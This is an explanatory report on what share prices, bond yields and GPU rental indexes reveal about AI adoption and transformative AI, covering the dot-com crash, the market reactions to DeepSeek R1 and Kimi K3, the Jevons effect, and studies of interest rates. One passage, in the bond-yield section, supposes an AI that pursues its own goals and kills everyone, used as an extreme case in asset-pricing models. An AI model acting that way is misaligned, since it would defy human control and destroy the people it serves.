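The internet boom is harder to reconcile with the idea that share prices forecast technological change, because the internet succeeded but most investors who bought at the peak lost heavily. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 78%, from a close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114 on 9 October 2002.

Internet use kept growing while the index lost most of its value. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied network traffic, estimated in *Internet traffic growth* (2003) that the main US networks carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 and 80,000 to 140,000 two years later, roughly four times as much.

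Long-distance bandwidth, the capacity to send data between cities, became much cheaper in the same period. Companies leased it under private contracts, so no single figure covers the whole market, but lease prices on the busiest routes fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002. Prices fell because supply had grown even faster than traffic. Telecom companies had laid huge amounts of optical fibre, and new equipment let each fibre carry far more data.

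This overbuilding happened partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would multiply by about 12.5 in one year and by almost 160 in two. It was actually doubling about once a year, so it grew about fourfold in two years. A company that had built for the claimed growth would have had roughly 40 times the capacity it needed after two years. Investors who correctly expected internet use to grow a lot could still be ruined because they had expected it to grow even faster.

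Traffic and the number of people online were better indicators of adoption than share prices, bandwidth prices or sellers' revenue. The share index fell after March 2000 while adoption kept growing. Bandwidth prices were ambiguous, like the price of tin in Hayek's example, because a fall could mean either weaker demand or greater supply. Sellers' revenue could also fall while use grew. If the price of bandwidth falls by 60% while traffic doubles, for example, spending on it falls by 20%.

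Traffic was also the hardest of the three to observe. The US government stopped running the main public network in 1995, and the private companies that took over published little about the traffic they carried, which helps explain how the 100-day claim survived so long. Share prices were available every minute, which may be one reason people relied on them. The episode also means the fall in AI shares in late 2026 is not, by itself, good evidence that people will use AI less.

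### How often do booms end in crashes?

The internet boom might have been an exception, so Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) looked for every similar boom in a US industry between 1928 and 2012. Their paper's title, *Bubbles for Fama*, refers to Eugene Fama's view that nobody can reliably identify bubbles in advance.

A run-up required an industry's shares to return at least 100% over two years and beat the general market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have returned at least 50% over five years, which excludes most recoveries from an earlier slump. A crash was a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after the industry first met these conditions. Of the 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash.

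The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. It was 20% after a run-up of 50%, 53% after one of 100% and 80% after one of 150%. The last figure is usually quoted as 12 crashes in 15 cases. Even if those cases were independent, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%, and it is less certain than that because several run-ups often belong to the same boom. A similar analysis of foreign markets found 53 crashes after 107 run-ups of at least 100%, a rate of about 50%, close to the American 53%.

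Yet selling after every American run-up would have gained an investor nothing on average. Over the next two years, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% and the other 19 gained 46%, so the average return was about zero. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise doesn't predict poor returns on average, but it does predict a higher risk of a crash.

The timing was also poor. In the cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked an average of six months after the industry first qualified, after rising another 30%. The time to the peak varied widely among the industries of the internet boom.

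| Industry | First qualified as a run-up | Months until the peak | Further rise before the peak | Largest fall within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | 17 | 113% | 68% |
| Computer software | March 1999 | 11 | 59% | 60% |
| Electronic equipment | December 1999 | 3 | 31% | 75% |
| Measuring and control equipment | February 2000 | 0 | 0% | 61% |

Someone who sold computer hardware shares as soon as the warning appeared would have missed a gain of more than 100%. In Germany, the warning came in March 1998, almost two years before the peak.

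Greenwood and colleagues improved the forecasts somewhat by considering more than the size of the rise. Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when companies had issued many new shares, and when newer companies had risen more than older ones. Growth in sales didn't help distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that didn't.

Crashes were equally poor predictors of a technology's future. Shares in car makers and electrical equipment companies had run-ups in 1928–29 that ended in crashes, but people kept buying cars and electrical goods in the decades that followed. Software shares had three run-ups, beginning in 1978, 1992 and 1999, and only the third was followed by a crash within two years.

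## What did investors read into DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3?

Share prices fell sharply after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and again after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both labs are Chinese, and both models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run their trained parameters. The models came close to the best American ones in published tests. Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank compares the two reactions in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026). The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell the most.

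| | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

Taboga measures each change from the closing price on the first date to the closing price on the last. The R1 figures cover one trading day, because 24 January 2025 was a Friday, and the K3 figures cover two. Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese labs whose main business is their own AI models.

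### One kind of news or two?

Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about how much computing power AI needs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, a comparable reasoning model. DeepSeek also said that training R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. The Stanford AI Index estimated training costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If labs could train and run strong models this cheaply, they might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

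Taboga interprets K3 as news of another supplier at existing prices. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used about twice as many tokens as the median model to complete the same tests. It was also the slowest of the six models compared. Running all the tests with K3 cost 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.4 times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. So K3 didn't undercut Zhipu on price, but it replaced GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring open-weight model, which could explain why Zhipu's shares fell so far.

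Taboga warns that these are unadjusted returns, not the abnormal returns of an event study, so they don't estimate what the releases caused. Both periods fell in an earnings season. The July period also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. Other news may have made the losses larger or smaller, so the figures aren't upper limits on the models' effects.

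The wider fall in chip shares probably matters a lot when interpreting the market's reaction to K3. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that a chip index lost about 10% over the week. If this was the index that Taboga used, it had already fallen by roughly 4% before K3 came out. The other news makes it less difficult to interpret Nvidia's 17% fall in January 2025, after R1, because that fall was almost twice the chip index's and more than ten times the S&P 500's. In July 2026, Nvidia fell less than the chip index.

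The comparison is also incomplete for Chinese labs, because Zhipu and MiniMax weren't listed in January 2025 and nobody knows how far their shares would have fallen after R1. Taboga suggests that Alibaba held up after K3 because its other assets, such as cloud infrastructure and existing customers, help it make money from AI. But if AI models made up 5% of a company's value, a 35% drop in their worth would lower its share price by less than 2% even without that help.

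Some investors treated K3 as a repeat of R1. Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes fears that Chinese progress would reduce the need for American spending on chips and data centres. The chipmaker TSMC fell 7% on 17 July despite reporting a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, according to IBTimes Australia's *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*. Taboga's account explains Zhipu's larger fall, compared with Nvidia's, better than it explains why chip shares fell at all.

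Prices for the unlisted American labs add little evidence. Pre-listing futures on OpenAI fell 5.0% and those on Anthropic 1.8%. An analyst at the broker IG estimated that K3 had reduced the two labs' combined value by $314 billion. Even if both had fallen 5%, a $314 billion loss would mean they had been worth more than $6 trillion together, far above any valuation they received in 2026.

### Why did R1 take a week?

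R1's weights, test results and price were public on 20 January 2025. US shares then traded for four days before Nvidia's 17% fall. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million training cost a month before the fall, in its 27 December 2024 report on the base model. If prices always reflected public information, as the semistrong form of market efficiency holds, investors should have reacted sooner.

*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) describes prompt attention to R1 in machine-learning circles, but wider public attention peaked on 27 January. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. The market may have reacted late because few investors could judge the technical claims for themselves, and those who could weren't willing to bet enough money to move the price.

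Investors also learned some new things during the week as outsiders tested the model and reported on it, which makes the delay look less like a failure to read the news. The app's success was evidence that people wanted to use R1, which by itself would suggest more demand for chips. That success therefore explains why investors started paying attention better than it explains why they sold Nvidia.

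Investors identified the company responsible for the Challenger explosion by the end of the day, but they had only a few companies to consider. With R1, they had to judge whether DeepSeek's own cost figures were credible, whether other labs could copy its methods, and what those labs would do with the savings. A week is a short time to answer these questions, and investors hadn't settled them when prices fell.

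Investors reacted much faster to K3. Zhipu's shares fell 28.5% on 17 July, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). By then, investors had R1 as a precedent, and it is easier to see that a new model competes with Zhipu's than to work out what cheaper training means for Nvidia. Two cases can't show that markets have become better at absorbing technical news. Investors who remember R1 may react quickly because they apply the old interpretation without checking whether it fits.

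The delay also complicates research on price moves around model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* lists R1 twice in its calendar of events, once for the release and once for "market recognition" on 27 January. The later date is useful for studying which shares moved together. But a researcher who chooses it because prices moved that day can't use the result to show that investors react promptly to new models.

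### Where the January 2025 argument failed

Soon after the fall, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) described the question facing Nvidia as how many top-of-the-line chips labs needed. The pessimistic answer was that AI had become cheaper to train and use, so labs would buy fewer chips and chipmakers would earn less than expected.

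AI had become much cheaper to use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen roughly a thousandfold in two years. The evidence that training had also become cheap is weaker. DeepSeek's training cost figure was self-reported, and it left out earlier research and experiments, so it understates what a rival would have to spend to develop such a model from scratch.

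Investors' reasoning failed at the prediction that labs would buy fewer chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, then to $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Revenue doesn't show how many chips Nvidia sold, since the price per chip can change, but it does show how much customers spent, which is what Nvidia's investors had worried about. The company had also committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so it evidently expected demand to last.

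Use of AI models grew even faster. Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Some of this growth must come from customers who previously bought elsewhere. Closed models from the four leading US labs fell from 64% to 23% of the total, but their use still grew almost 40-fold.

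Treating the amount of AI work as fixed was a mistake, because developers used cheaper tokens for more tasks. They also built systems that use more tokens per task by reasoning at length or carrying out many steps.

Spending on chips rose, so the expected damage to profits didn't appear either. Nvidia's net income in the quarter to October 2026 was $65.3 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8%.

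The same argument was weaker for K3 because K3 wasn't much cheaper to use than its closest rivals. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Nvidia's revenue in the first full quarter after K3's release was 20% higher than in the previous quarter, although customers had probably placed many of the orders behind that revenue before the model came out.

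### The Jevons effect

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would make Britain burn more of it, because cheaper power would create new uses. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and attributes an "explosion of demand" to DeepSeek's low prices. Fund managers had made this argument soon after Nvidia's shares fell. "Everyone suddenly became an expert in the Jevons Paradox," Kunal Kothari of Aviva Investors said, according to VOI's *Jevons Paradox*.

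The effect doesn't follow from lower prices alone. Suppose that one unit of AI work needs c hours of chip time, that its price is proportional to c, and that customers buy Q units at that price. Total chip time is then

R = c × Q(c)

When c falls, R rises only if Q grows by a larger factor than c falls. For small changes, this means the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price, must be greater than 1. After a 90% price cut, use must grow more than tenfold. The table shows what happens after such a cut if the elasticity stays constant.

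| Elasticity | Use, as a multiple of the old level | Chip time, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.11 | 12.9 | 1.29 |

The lowest and highest elasticities in the table come from studies of OpenRouter. Lisk (2026), a student study, estimates an average of 0.78, which would mean that cheaper AI reduces the need for chips. Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is no Jevons effect in the short run, although their estimate of 1.11 seems to support one. They compared companies that offer the same open-weight model at different prices. A company that cuts its price wins customers from the others, so its own sales respond more strongly than total use of AI does.

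During a temporary discount on two OpenAI models in July and August 2026, daily use of one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose 13.8-fold, but most of the share OpenAI gained came from other labs, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. *State of AI* (2026) finds that overall demand responds little to price, although some very cheap models spread to so many new tasks that their total use rose sharply.

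These estimates mostly capture quick responses on one marketplace. A company may need a year to build AI into its products after the price falls, and Demirer and colleagues leave open whether a Jevons effect appears over periods that long.

The evidence doesn't establish that the growth in chip demand was "Jevons paradox in practice", as Taboga calls it. Models also improved between 2025 and 2026, so demand for chips might have grown even if AI had not become cheaper. Demirer and colleagues report that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, which suggests that many customers moved to better models instead of saving money. The January 2025 argument failed whatever the cause, but investors would have reason to expect the next gain in efficiency to increase demand for chips only if cheaper AI caused this growth.

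### Was it reasonable to sell?

A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. Suppose Nvidia is worth 100 if demand for chips holds up and 40 if cheaper AI makes that demand collapse. If investors first ignore the risk of a collapse and then give it a 28% chance, the share price should fall from 100 to about 83, a drop of 17%. Investors would still think demand will probably hold up, and if it does, that one outcome isn't enough to show that they misjudged the odds.

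On the evening of the share price fall, Kahn (2025) was already arguing in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that DeepSeek might be less of a danger to Nvidia than many people assumed. Investors had to weigh that view against the chance of a real change in how labs build AI, and they had little evidence about how customers would respond to lower prices.

The timing of the sell-off is harder to defend because the training-cost figure was already a month old. But R1 did show that DeepSeek could turn the cheap general-purpose model from its December report into a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1.

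Investors could also have worried about Nvidia's margins without expecting it to sell fewer chips. Customers who need less computing for each task may settle for cheaper chips from other makers, which would force Nvidia to lower its prices. Nvidia's margins can fall even while its sales are growing quickly. In November 2026, it forecast that its gross margin would fall to between 71% and 72% the following quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Gross profit would still rise from about $87 billion to $93 billion, and the lower margin may have nothing to do with cheaper models.

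The threat to margins is more direct for labs that sell models. Two weeks after K3 came out, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the cut to efficiency gains, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. If Luna's costs fell by less than its price, OpenAI's margin on it shrank even though the technology had improved.

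## Do bond yields show that investors expect transformative AI?

Investors who trade shares after a release such as R1 or K3 have to guess which companies will keep the gains from better AI. Buyers of US government bonds don't have to, because the bonds pay the same amount whichever AI company profits most. If AI news moves the price of these bonds, investors have probably changed how they value future money in general, which would be a change in r in the present-value formula for shares.

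A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it pays out, and it rises when the bond's price falls. A bond that pays $100 in 20 years costs about $67 at a yield of 2% and about $55 at 3%. Investors also demand a higher yield when they expect inflation, so yields can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists therefore prefer inflation-linked bonds, which the US Treasury has issued since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is roughly the real interest rate, the return after inflation.

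### Why expected growth or extinction should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates can help forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The paper considers two extreme cases. In one, AI does what people want and raises world economic growth above 30% a year. In the other, AI pursues its own goals and kills everyone.

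The argument assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. Anyone who expects to be far richer in 2040 therefore has little reason to save for 2040 and some reason to borrow against that future wealth. Someone who expects to be dead by then also has little reason to save. If more people hold either belief, they save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate. If markets are efficient, rates should rise as soon as investors come to expect transformative AI, perhaps decades before it arrives.

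Chow and colleagues first made this case in an online post in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The formula behind the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now simply because it is sooner), δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the expected growth of consumption. Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another when the interest rate changes.

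Suppose impatience is 1%, σ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. If people expect growth of 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If they expect growth of 30%, the rate is 31%, which would be unprecedented. If expected growth stays at 1% but the yearly risk of extinction is 10%, the rate is 12%. A high rate therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or a high risk of extinction.

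The formula already accounts for the chance that people who borrow because they fear extinction will survive and have to repay the loan. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds only one percentage point to the interest rate, because people still expect a 99% chance of surviving the year.

Chow and colleagues consider share prices much harder to interpret, because faster growth would raise both dividends and the discount rate, while fear of extinction would lower share prices.

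They also checked whether interest rates have followed growth expectations in the past, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but many of them estimated expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have predicted US inflation of about 3.7% for the following year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of that size can easily hide the effect of growth on real rates. The new evidence is more convincing, but it comes from countries that expected ordinary growth, far below 30% a year.

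### Objections

Even investors who are sure that transformative AI is coming may find it hard to profit from that belief. They can bet against long-term bonds by borrowing some, selling them and buying them back later. If the yield on the 20-year bond above rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by about a third. The investors can profit before the AI arrives if others come to share their belief. But that could take many years, during which the bet may lose money and a fund's clients may leave. A bet on extinction pays off only if other people become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings.

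Chow and colleagues don't rule out this kind of mispricing, which is one of the two explanations in their original post. But they answer the related objection that ordinary households ignore AI. They argue that interest rates would still reflect the prospect of transformative AI as long as traders in financial markets looked ahead.

Another objection is that people save more when they are unsure about the future. If V is the variance of consumption growth, the formula becomes

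r = ρ + δ + g/σ − V/(2σ²)

Chow and colleagues accept that AI news could lower interest rates if it increased uncertainty enough. Ordinary year-to-year variation in growth is far too small to do this. With σ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by only 0.02 points. Uncertainty about the average growth rate over decades matters much more, because its effects accumulate. In a version of the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, with σ = 0.5, a one-point rise in expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. Uncertainty of about 2.2 points in the average growth rate over 20 years would cancel that increase.

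The objection I would take most seriously is about who gets the gains.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". Interest rates depend on the prospects of the people who buy bonds, and AI might mostly enrich others. If the economy grows by 5% a year, the first example's formula gives a real rate of 6% when everyone shares equally in the growth, but 0% when bond buyers expect their own spending to shrink by 1% a year.

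Chow and colleagues examined models in which households face different risks and can't insure against them. The fear of losing income lowers interest rates in these models, but faster growth still raises them. This result depends on bond buyers' own incomes rising with the economy, which might not happen if AI replaces workers.

Even after growth, people could value an extra dollar as much as before if they cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours', or if new products always gave them something else to want. Chow and colleagues reply that rates would still rise as long as people cared at least partly about their own standard of living. They concede that new products could stop growth from raising rates, although the risk of extinction would still raise them.

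### What yields did around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields changed when labs released new models, which avoids having to know what interest rates would be in a world without AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about 30 trading days. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth.

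To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for when the first general AI system will arrive moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and the changes around the other 13 were not statistically significant.

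Other news also moves bond yields, so the fall could be a coincidence. To check, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often yields moved as much. In a second test, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, but it needs yield data from long after each release, so they had to drop releases after 7 July 2025.

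The table shows the resulting p-values. Each is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases and yields were unrelated and the test's other assumptions held. They include a correction for testing many bonds at once. The window is the number of trading days before and after each release.

| Test | All releases, 15-day window | All releases, 30-day window | Forecast moved earlier, 15-day window | Forecast moved earlier, 30-day window |
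|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.030 | 0.120 |

The evidence that yields fell around the releases is fairly good, especially for releases that brought the forecast forward. The evidence that yields stayed down for six weeks is weaker. A third test compared the size of each yield change with the size of the forecast change. It also found a clear relationship in the shorter window but none in the longer one.

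Yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. This could be because some outsiders see models early. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But something other than the releases could also have been moving yields. The March 2023 releases of GPT-4 and Claude, for example, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

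Andrews and Farboodi found that no single release accounts for the result, although dropping certain sets of two or three releases makes it statistically insignificant. At long maturities, the result also held when they controlled for economic surprises and when they drew the random dates from days with other scheduled news, such as US central bank meetings. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern over the same windows.

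### How large a change in beliefs?

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the Ramsey rule to estimate how much investors' beliefs would have had to change. They looked at the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for periods starting at least ten years ahead. In their model, a change in expected growth moves all these rates by the same amount, while a change in uncertainty has a bigger effect on the more distant ones.

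The rates shifted down by about 0.098 percentage points per release, with no significant tilt, so uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the fall. With σ = 0.5, each point of expected growth moves the rate by two points, so the average release would have cut expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points. Alternatively, it could have lowered the yearly probability of either extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points.

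These numbers are hard to believe when added up. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. For the other explanation to hold, the yearly probability that investors assign to an extreme outcome would have had to fall by 2.93 percentage points. They would have had to start with a probability at least that high, or about 26% per decade, and then become much less worried or hopeful while AI improved rapidly.

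Bond prices also provide direct evidence against explaining changes in yields by extreme outcomes alone. Ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) would be equally worthless after extinction, or in a world where everyone already had everything, so a change in the probability of either outcome should not affect the ratio of their prices. But the ratio did change at long maturities, possibly because investors expected lower inflation.

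The first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025), covered only 2023 and 2024 but included DeepSeek as a fifth lab. It compared simple averages. The 2026 version uses a regression that accounts for overlapping windows, which is necessary because more than half of its 30 releases came in 2025. The estimated effect has shrunk since the first version, which implied that each release cut expected growth by 0.066 points with σ = 0.5.

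In 2025 Andrews and Farboodi suggested that the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth, but the 2026 version of their paper says the data can't show whether growth expectations fell or rose.

### Open-weight models

Most of the models in these samples are closed rather than open-weight. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) extended the analysis to 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open-weight. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about the same amount around the median open-weight release. Across all 47 models, the change was close to zero.

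This makes it less likely that investors were responding to AI capability itself, since open and closed models use similar technology. They may instead have been responding to who would benefit, because open-weight models could spread the gains more widely than closed models, which may concentrate them among a few companies. Firms might also borrow more to build their own systems around open-weight models, which would push up interest rates.

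The evidence for a difference between open and closed releases is stronger than the evidence that yields rise around open ones, because some of Björkegren's tests can't distinguish that rise from the general trend. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yield movements by a model's test score or distance from the frontier.

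Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which casts some doubt on Andrews and Farboodi's main result. They report that yields still fall around good-news releases when they add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, though the statistical evidence is weaker. Their larger sample has a much smaller share of open-weight models than Björkegren's, which may partly explain the disagreement.

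### Could good news about AI lower yields?

Several economists have proposed ways yields could fall even though investors expect AI to speed up growth. Caleb Maresca's model, presented in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), develops the objection about unequal gains. In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. People who rely on wages expect to become poorer, so they save more and buy safe bonds. In Maresca's main calculation, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

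In Ricardo Caballero's 2026 model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save a larger share of their money than others do. Their extra saving lowers interest rates, which helps keep share prices high and pay for more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer. If the model is right, low interest rates are partly a result of the AI boom.

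*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) questions whether falling yields mean investors have become pessimistic about growth. It suggests faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US government default should fall around good-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year insurance. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because concerns about government debt may extend well beyond five years.

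None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise around the releases when the Metaculus forecast moved to a later date. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases may have been mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 points around the 13 supposedly bad releases and by 1.3 points around the 17 good ones. Most of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because after that the forecast was too close to 100% to rise much.

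### What can low interest rates rule out?

Andrews and Farboodi's "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" measures how bond yields changed around AI model releases. A fall in expected growth after a release is weak evidence of how much growth investors expected to begin with. Marginal Revolution answered the title's question with "No" when it quoted the abstract of the September 2025 version, but a claim that markets don't expect transformative AI has to rely on the level of interest rates, as Chow and colleagues' original argument did.

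But low rates can't show whether investors put the probability of transformative AI at 1% or 10%. Suppose investors in 2023 were buying an inflation-linked bond that would pay out in 2043. With impatience of 1%, ordinary growth of 1% and σ = 1, its yield would be 2% if transformative AI were impossible. The table shows the yield if investors thought AI might raise growth to 30% a year from 2033, or might cause extinction before 2043.

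| Probability | Yield if AI would raise growth to 30% | Yield if AI would cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.05% | 2.05% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 5.5% |

Raising the probability of transformative AI from 1% to 10% adds only about half a percentage point to the yield. Assuming even faster growth would hardly change this, because the bond keeps its full value in the 90% of cases without transformative AI. Its price can therefore fall by at most 10%, which over 20 years adds about half a percentage point to the annual yield.

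Economists don't know the normal level of real interest rates precisely enough to detect such a small difference. Rachel (2025) estimates that the natural rate, the real interest rate the economy tends towards once temporary disturbances have passed, is between 0% and 1.2%. AI could raise it, but so could a retreat from global trade or weaker demand for safe assets. Real rates could therefore be low even if investors think there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

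Bond yields are better evidence against the view that investors think transformative AI is more likely than not, because that belief should add more than three percentage points to the yield in this example. But this depends on bond buyers sharing in the growth. If Maresca is right, long-term yields would barely move, or would fall, even if investors were confident that transformative AI was coming.

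A rise in bond yields wouldn't be enough to show that investors expect transformative AI. The yield on an ordinary government bond includes compensation for expected inflation, and heavy government borrowing can also push it up. A forecaster would have to estimate how much these other causes contributed before attributing any of the rise to AI.

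## How are GPU rental rates measured, and why do the indexes disagree?

GPU rental rates vary by source far more than the yield on a ten-year US government bond, which is nearly the same at every data service. In early December 2026, Ornn, a start-up that arranges rentals of computing time and publishes prices for it, put the rent of Nvidia's B200 chip at $8.92 an hour. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put it at $6.62. Both figures could be right, because the two firms collect different prices.

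### What a quoted rate leaves open

A rental price of $3 an hour for an H100 could refer to many different products, even though the H100 is a single, older Nvidia model. Each price in Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026) has a code that names the chip, its memory, the type of service, the region and the billing terms. The code still leaves out the number of chips and the network between them. Training a large model may require thousands of chips with fast connections, while many smaller jobs need only one chip.

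Rates also vary widely by provider. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's cloud in early 2026. In early March, Ornn's index listed the same chip at $2.31 an hour, according to the investor Tunguz.

Longer contracts are usually cheaper, but not always. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $2.20 to $3.00 on demand and $1.45 to $2.00 on a one-year contract, about a third less at the midpoint. By April 2026, Silicon Data (2026), another price publisher, found that long contracts were no longer meaningfully cheaper and sometimes cost more, because buyers wanted to be sure of getting chips.

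The word "spot" is also ambiguous. In commodity markets, a spot price is the price for immediate delivery, while in cloud computing, a spot instance is a cheaper rental that the provider can interrupt to reclaim the chip. A "spot" index could therefore cover ordinary on-demand rentals, interruptible ones or both.

Finally, a quoted rate may be an asking price or the price of a completed deal. SemiAnalysis says that providers usually keep their on-demand price fixed for long periods while the share of chips in use rises and falls. When every chip is taken, no new customer can rent at the posted price. A chart of posted prices can therefore stay flat while a shortage worsens, then jump when providers change their prices.

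### How the publishers collect prices

SemiAnalysis has two measures of the H100's rental price. Each month it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers about one-year contracts and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against completed transactions, including a few that it arranged itself. The published rates are generally based on the customer paying 25% in advance.

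Its other measure is an hourly composite, which also exists for the B200 and the older A100. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the firm gathers prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, reduces them to one price per provider and averages them, giving hyperscalers more weight. It rejects implausible price jumps and temporarily reuses a provider's last price when a new one is missing. For the H100 only, it also includes results from its contract surveys. It doesn't disclose the exact weights.

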